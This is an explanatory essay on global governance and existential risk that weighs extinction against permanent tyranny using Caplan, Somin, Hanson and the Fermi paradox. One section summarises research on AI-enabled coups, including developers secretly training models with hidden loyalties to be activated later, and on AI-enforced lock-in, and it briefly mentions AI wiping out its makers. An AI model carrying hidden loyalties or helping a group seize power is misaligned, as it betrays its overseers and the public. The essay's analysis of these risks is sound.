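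These are reasons to expect a world state to outlast an empire, but they don't establish that it would survive for thousands of years. Wendt admits that outside shocks could break it up, and its members' ideas of fair treatment would keep changing. The European Union, which he and the liberals both use as a model, lost Britain in 2020.

Even rare failures of a world system would matter. Suppose the system keeps the risk of extinction at one in 1,000 per century but has a 5% chance of breaking up each century. After a break-up, the risk returns to one in six per century for two centuries before people unite again. Humanity would then last about 6,700 years on average, compared with 100,000 if the system never broke up. Nearly all the risk would come from the periods without a world system, so making the system more durable could help more than making it slightly safer.

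A system of world governance would be harder to sustain if people settled other worlds. Jebari and Adler note that Deudney considers his system of mutual restraint stable only as long as Earth is the sole geopolitical actor. If Mars or the asteroids became independent, anarchy would return on a larger scale. A government might keep the solar system united, but a message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years, so a government on Earth could not resolve a crisis there.

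Some people hope that settling other planets would end the time of perils. If five worlds each had an independent one-in-six chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be about one in 7,800. Thorstad replies that the risks would not be independent. Settlement would help against asteroids, since two planets are very unlikely to be hit in quick succession, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Most of the danger comes from engineered germs and AI, which could travel between planets, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence able to take over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to establish them, far too long to make the time of perils short.

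### The silence of other civilizations

If humans could observe other species that had reached the same stage, they could count how many survived. So far they have found none. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and a civilization travelling at a small fraction of the speed of light could have crossed it many times by now. The puzzle of why nobody seems to have done so is called the Fermi paradox.

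Robin Hanson's 1998 essay, *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?*, starts from the observation that we see no civilization spreading through space. For a lifeless planet to produce one, molecules must begin to copy themselves, complex cells and animals must evolve, and one species must develop intelligence and technology and then survive long enough to leave home. Hanson concluded that at least one step must be extremely improbable, or several must be very hard, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humans have already passed it if the improbable step was the origin of life, but their prospects are poor if it lies between inventing dangerous technology and settling the stars.

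A failure of global governance could be the filter that explains the silence only if nearly every intelligent species divided into rival groups, invented weapons it could not control and destroyed itself. Suppose 1,000 civilizations in the galaxy had reached humanity's present stage. If each had a 99% chance of destroying itself, independently of the others, about ten would be expected to survive, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. For complete silence to be as likely as not, the failure rate would have to be 99.93%.

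It is hard to believe that a political problem would destroy nearly every intelligent species. Some might live under a single government before they invented nuclear weapons, be much less aggressive than humans, or simply be lucky. Destruction by AI is an especially weak explanation for why we see no other civilizations, because a machine that wiped out its makers might spread through the galaxy itself and be just as visible. A species could also solve its political problems and then stay at home, as Deudney recommends for humans, but this explanation too requires nearly every species to make the same choice.

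The silence may need no such explanation. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes largely from a mistake in handling uncertainty. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of stars with suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. They often use a single best guess for each factor, even though some guesses could be wrong by many powers of ten.

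In one of the paper's examples, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is nine factors multiplied together, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If scientists use the average of 0.1 for every factor, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if they use the full range of each factor, about 21% of galaxies turn out empty. The average is still 100, but some galaxies have a great many civilizations and others have none.

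Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, using ranges meant to reflect what scientists know, put the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The greatest uncertainty is about how easily life begins, a step that humans have already passed. The absence of visible civilizations is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only slight evidence that civilizations tend to destroy themselves. If no other species within sight ever learned to build such weapons, that absence is no evidence of how often species survive after learning to build them.

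## Could strong global governance be worse than the dangers it removes?

A world government that lasted for thousands of years would also give bad rulers that long to do harm. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (eds. Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). A totalitarian government uses surveillance, an official ideology and mass violence to try to make its whole population serve the state. Such governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. None has yet lasted a century, and Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments are inherently short-lived or whether this was luck.

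### How tyrannies have ended

In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that foreign armies toppled Hitler's government after less than thirteen years. The Soviet and Chinese governments killed far fewer people after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors relaxed the system.

Caplan thinks foreign rivals help explain why a totalitarian ruler's successors loosen control. A dictatorship outlives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it. But a country that competes with freer ones has to let its rising officials learn about them, or it falls dangerously behind. Those officials see how people live elsewhere, and some stop believing in their own system. Free countries also take in defectors, who can describe what they escaped. A totalitarian world state would face no foreign armies, its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and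 its opponents would have nowhere to flee.

A global dictatorship would still have to find loyal successors. Caplan fears that technology could solve that problem, or postpone it by extending dictators' lives. In a passage reproduced on Econlib, he imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically, and a more advanced state that breeds loyal citizens in test tubes. Genes influence political attitudes only loosely, so the tests would miss many sceptics, but they would still serve the party's purpose if few sceptics reached the top.

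Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last at least a thousand more, at 5%, as Econlib (2008) records. In the chapter he also says how the figure would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
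| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and governments regulate it heavily | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, but unification may not cause the whole difference. The world could become a single country because a totalitarian power conquered the rest, and the 25% includes such cases. A union that democracies formed by consent could be considerably safer.

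Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork. 80,000 Hours estimates the risk of lasting totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan's overall figure is close to that, at about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. In a database of risk estimates, Aird (2020) notes that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong listed bad global governance among threats to civilization in 2015, but did not believe anyone could quantify its chance of ending civilization for good.

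Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But he advises people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to "consider the possibility that unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks fascists and communists won support by claiming that some grave problem justified enormous sacrifices, and that fear of extinction could be used to win support in the same way.

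### What people would lose without other countries

A world government could do serious harm without becoming totalitarian. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that even a democratic world government would leave people with nowhere else to go. People who live under a bad government today can sometimes move to a better one. Somin thinks this "foot voting" is more effective than voting in elections, because a family that emigrates changes the government it lives under, while a single ballot almost never changes the result. He considers global despotism a graver danger than the loss of exit, but a less likely one.

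Most voters have little reason to study politics because one vote matters so little. Somin expects voters' ignorance to get worse under a world government, since Americans, Africans and Chinese would all have to judge policies for each other's countries. The incentive to learn would hardly change, because one vote among 150 million others already has almost no effect. The added harm would come from voters having more unfamiliar places and problems to understand.

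Somin also values competition between governments. Countries that want investment and skilled workers have a reason to adopt better policies, and they can copy one another's successes. The example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. He concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions, though many governments restrict movement even within their own borders.

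Bostrom accepts much of this in his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, where he warns that global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity. A world government captured by a harmful ideology or an interest group might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Such a government would also be further from ordinary people than national governments, so it might seem less legitimate and serve the public interest less well. Bostrom adds that the surveillance he discusses could make people afraid to say anything unusual.

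In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn that remedies for existential risk can themselves do great harm, and that a small and unrepresentative group of researchers has largely decided which futures are worth protecting. People who believe that trillions of future lives are at stake can justify almost any sacrifice by those now living. A commenter on the EA Forum's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that surveillance against engineered germs is useful only if the government running it stops the pandemic and does nothing worse with the surveillance afterwards. Very good vaccines or protective equipment would carry no such danger.

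Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that nation-states are better at dealing with existential threats because citizens know whom to hold responsible. He also considers nation-states less dangerous to humanity than a global sovereign "emboldened by a crusading faith to save Mankind". His point about responsibility is strong when a government fails its own people, but Brazilians can't vote out a foreign government whose laboratory releases a deadly germ.

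### One mistake for everyone

Robin Hanson has compared a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it is ever suicidal. To live to 83, that person has to survive about a thousand months. If the risk of a suicidal mood were one in 1,000 each month, the person would have only a 37% chance of reaching 83. A 99% chance would require a monthly risk of about one in 100,000. Separate countries can also adopt disastrous policies, but they rarely all do so at once. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, but only in China.

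Governments can protect themselves against moods better than individuals can. A constitution can require a drastic decision to pass several votes over several years. If a fatal proposal had a 1% chance of passing each of three votes, and the votes were independent, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of becoming law. In practice the votes would not be independent, because people who share an ideology can hold power for decades.

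Whether a single authority is safer than many governments depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose every government has a 1% chance of making some terrible error. If the error destroys only the country that makes it, ten independent countries are almost certain not to perish together, while a world government has a 1% chance of destroying everyone. If one country's error would kill everyone, ten countries have a 9.6% chance of causing extinction, while the world government still has a 1% chance. Hanson's argument is therefore convincing for bad economic policies and political manias, but the same reasoning supports a world government for engineered germs and uncontrolled superintelligence.

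### Regulating growth to a halt

Hanson also worries that a world authority could regulate useful technology out of existence. When one country bans something, others can usually carry on and show whether the ban was a mistake. The history of nuclear power suggests that this protection is limited. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how American regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer profitable. The rules applied only in the United States but seem to have held back research everywhere, and countries that build reactors still use designs from before 1970.

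In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson asks why other countries did not seize the advantage in nuclear power that the United States had given up. The great powers may have discouraged them, because nuclear power is so close to nuclear weapons, and only a few countries could afford to develop it. He also suspects a more general cause. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he writes that he once thought global policies would require a world government, which would suffer from "rot and accountability" problems. He now believes that policymaking elites in different countries share a culture, so their policies converge without a world government.

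If Hanson is right, much of the danger of stagnation already exists, so a world government would add less to it than critics suppose. It would still remove the last exceptions, because a country can now ignore the consensus and prove it wrong, while a region of a world state might need permission to try.

The losses from slower growth build up over time. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1% is less than three times as large. Stagnation could also raise the risk of extinction. In Aschenbrenner's model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, so a world that stopped growing too early could remain in its most dangerous period. A ban on one technology need not cause stagnation, but AI might speed up research in nearly every field, so a long halt to AI could slow growth more than most bans would.

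### How AI could make a regime permanent

Every dictator so far has depended on other people to drive the tanks, collect the taxes and guard the prisons, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union planned to storm the Russian parliament, but the elite troops they were counting on would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could replace soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might openly build military and government systems that obey only him. A developer might secretly train widely used AI models to be loyal to one person, and activate that loyalty later. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. The paper recommends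 that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

Once in power, such a group could use AI to watch for opposition and keep ahead of any rival in weapons. But its members would still die, and their successors might hold different beliefs. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

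The argument depends on how well computers can preserve information. Each generation reinterprets a written constitution, but an AI that understood what its founders wanted could keep applying the same understanding to new cases. The institution would store many copies of the AI and compare them regularly. If each copy had an independent 1% chance per year of developing a particular error, and the majority overruled the rest, the chance that the error would prevail in a given year would be about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in two billion with eleven. An institution that controlled the whole world would have no human enemies able to destroy every copy.

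Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is possible, but do not claim that it is likely. A dictator would also need an AI that reliably pursued his goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, and a dictator who tried too early might lose control of it, which could lead to extinction. Progress on alignment would therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but would also make permanent tyranny easier.

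This outcome could also arise without a world government. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely route may be that a totalitarian regime takes over one powerful country, entrenches itself, and then influences everyone else's future. A country that won the race to superintelligence could impose its rule on the world without a global institution already in place, so an agreement that stopped the race would also close off this path to tyranny. But if a global body ran the only project allowed to build such a system, as some plans propose, its managers would have the exclusive access to superintelligence that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

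### Keeping a powerful authority narrow

Supporters of global governance usually answer that it could be strong without being broad. The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes a world body whose only task is to guarantee that people can leave any society they dislike. Nations could otherwise live as they pleased. The post cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a real body with a narrow task. The agency has never tried to run any country's schools or courts, which is reassuring, but it also has no army and could not disarm a great power.

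A global body able to disarm a nuclear power would need superior force. If it had its own army, stronger than any country's, no country could stop it from exceeding its mandate. If it relied on its members' armies, those armies could refuse to serve a tyrant, but they could also refuse to fight a nuclear power that had broken the rules.

Dividing control of the force could help. Suppose, for example, that five bodies each hold a key to the authority's weapons. Over some period, each body has a 5% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. When the authority has good reason to act, each body has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing.

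| Who must approve | Chance that a tyrant gains control | Chance that a justified action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 5% | 20% |
| Any three of the five | 0.12% | 6% |
| All five | About 1 in 3 million | 67% |

A majority rule does better than a single body in both respects, as long as the five fail independently. But one ideology might come to dominate all five, and great powers would probably demand keys of their own. If the accused country held one key, a justified action against it would fail 18% of the time. The failure rate would rise to 49% if an ally held another key and always took its side.

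Somin doubts that divisions of power would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has gained power over time, especially in crises, and preventing extinction could easily mean one crisis after another. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship, as in his example, the risk over a century would be 63%. He gives 37%, which is the chance that democracy would survive. To keep the risk at 5% per century, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 2,000.

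A government can also give emergency powers an expiry date. Roman dictators originally served for no more than six months, but in 82 BC Sulla took the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. But expiry dates also end protections that people still need, as when New START expired in February 2026. If a world authority needed a new mandate every ten years and had a 95% chance of getting it each time, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred.

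Giving individuals a right to leave would do little to weaken protection against extinction, provided they had somewhere to go. It is harder to give countries that right, because a country could leave and then build a forbidden weapon that would endanger everyone. The draft agreement on superintelligence therefore requires departing members to give up their large chip clusters first. Countries could keep the right to leave every other arrangement.

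The most promising way to make a global authority both strong and safe may be to give it power only to prevent things. In Deudney's scheme, a global agency would hold part of each country's launch codes. It could stop a nuclear attack but could not launch one, so a tyrant who captured the agency would not gain an arsenal. Switches that disable AI chips would work similarly, though they would give their owner far more influence once hospitals and power grids depended on AI. Neither measure would restrain a great power that refused to adopt it.

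### The risks of anarchy

Critics of world government can make the present order look safer than it is. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) accuses people who study catastrophic risk of a libertarian bias, because they notice governments' crimes but overlook the deaths when nobody governs. He claims that having no government affected the average Somali more than the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average Soviet citizen. The comparison is debatable, since Stalin's famines and purges killed millions, and it concerns anarchy within a country rather than between countries, but his broader complaint is fair. Hughes thinks the lack of effective global governance already does more harm than such governance would, and he proposes a standing UN army and stronger international police to deal with people who break treaties on biological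 weapons.

In *Singleton*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor born in the Soviet Union fears a world government that would make that country look like a utopia. Another argues that a world government would turn conflicts between countries into conflicts between political parties, which are usually less dangerous. But conflicts within a state can also be terrible. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed at least 20 million people, more than most wars between countries. A civil war in a world state could be worse still if each side seized part of the state's arsenal.

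### Comparing the two dangers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of extinction without strong global governance, and that governance would cut this to 4% but add a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and permanent tyranny is *t* times as bad, the expected loss is 10 without governance and 4 + 5*t* with it. Governance is therefore the worse option if *t* is greater than 1.2.

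| How bad tyranny is compared with extinction | Loss without governance | Loss with governance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 10 | 6.5 |
| Equally bad | 10 | 9 |
| 1.2 times as bad | 10 | 10 |
| Twice as bad | 10 | 14 |

If a free future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a tyranny more than 1.2 times as bad as extinction is worth less than −0.2. Anyone who rates a tyranny that low must think it considerably better for humanity to die out than to live under it forever. Some people would think that about a regime that tortured most of its subjects, but few would think it about a dull and intrusive bureaucracy.

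How bad a tyranny would be also depends on whether it is permanent. Ord, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, calls a dystopia that leaves humanity's later chances intact "a dark age in our story", not an existential catastrophe. If humanity could otherwise expect 100,000 good years, a worthless thousand-year tyranny followed by full recovery would destroy 1% as much value as immediate extinction. For people who care only about those now living, a thousand-year tyranny is no better than a permanent one, but they may also think being killed is much worse than being oppressed.

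The world without strong governance might also risk tyranny, for instance if one country won the race to superintelligence. If that risk were 3%, then accepting the 5% risk under governance would add only 2 percentage points. Governance would then be the better choice unless tyranny was more than three times as bad as extinction.

Published guesses give a less favourable result, though they are hardly firmer than invented numbers. According to Aird's database, Ord thinks that certainty of peace between the great powers would remove about a tenth of this century's existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. Caplan's 25% risk of long-lasting tyranny under a single world state, spread evenly over ten centuries, is 2.8% per century. If that tyranny were permanent and a world state did nothing except end great-power war, it would be worth having only if tyranny was less than about 0.6 times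 as bad as extinction. If it also halved the 10% risk that Ord assigns to AI that does not share human goals, the break-even point would rise to about 2.4 times as bad.

Safeguards against tyranny can also weaken a government's protection against extinction. In the invented example, a rule that halved the risk of tyranny without weakening the government would raise the break-even point from 1.2 to 2.4. But if the same rule made the government so slow that it cut the risk of extinction only from 10% to 7%, the break-even point would stay at 1.2. If tyranny and extinction were equally bad, a safeguard would be worth adopting only if the share of the tyranny risk it removed was more than 1.2 times the share of the protection it gave up.
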